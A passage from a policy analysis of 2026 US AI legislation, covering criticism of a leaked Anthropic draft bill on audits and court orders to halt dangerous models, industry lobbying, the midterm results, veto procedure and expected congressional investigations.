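| Company security, escaped models and automated AI research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft required a judge to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. He thought a court order would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

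Hashim also criticized the draft for never letting Commerce set standards for evaluators or for a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. He said the thresholds came from California law and that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defense and rejects most of it. He thinks a frontier model can cause irreversible damage, so officials must be able to "take it down first" and argue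 afterward. They already did this with Fable, he writes, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion", and he would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, having lost two products to a letter that gave no details. But Cimino also said the draft would leave export controls in place. If so, Commerce could have bypassed the new court procedure and sent the same letter. The court procedure would have been slower, so a commerce secretary in a hurry would probably have chosen the letter. Mowshowitz's proposal would help only if Congress also restricted the use of export controls to stop models.

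The leak is also relevant to Kelly's complaint. Companies lobby Congress as well as presidents, and a company that supplies the first draft can shape the debate before the public knows it is happening. OpenAI was also pressing congressional offices for national safety requirements in September, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* puts Meta's lobbying spending at $6.5 million and Google's at $3.35 million.

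A bill must survive public votes, and opponents have time to read it. Within days of the leak, criticism had pushed Anthropic to promise changes, whereas Sacks's call to Trump worked before the order's drafters knew about it. But a few members can stop a bill at many stages, so the executives Kelly mentioned might be able to prevent a statute even though they could not undo one with a single call. Congress therefore gives an advantage to companies that want no law at all.

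### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. The White House soon called off a technology panel that was to include Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Rowe (2026), *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Industry campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, which could make members less afraid to support new rules. Any bill the old Congress does not pass by early January, including the FRONTIER Act and Kelly's fund, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

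Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote on X on December 7 that he would work closely on binding state and federal rules in the coming months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He supports mandatory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build its successors. He also wants rules that could delay or block a dangerous model. He conceded that the October draft's preemption wording was too broad, and said federal law should mainly set minimum standards. If Anthropic follows through, one of the largest developers will be opposing a federal limit on how strict state rules can be.

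Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. A bill can also become law without his signature if he takes no action for 10 days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. That would let him avoid both endorsing regulation and fighting a popular bill.

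Trump has sought a limit on state AI laws since 2025 and would most likely demand one in return for signing a bill. Democrats will be in a stronger position to refuse, or to demand binding federal standards in exchange. They could also attach AI rules to an annual defense or intelligence bill that he would be reluctant to veto, though his allies resisted the Senate Intelligence Committee's attempts to direct NSA testing this way. He may accept duties for companies more readily than limits on his own power to shut down their models, and Rozenshtein cares more about those limits.

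The new majority can investigate without Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Committees could demand the unpublished August framework and the government's evidence against Fable, though the administration could resist.
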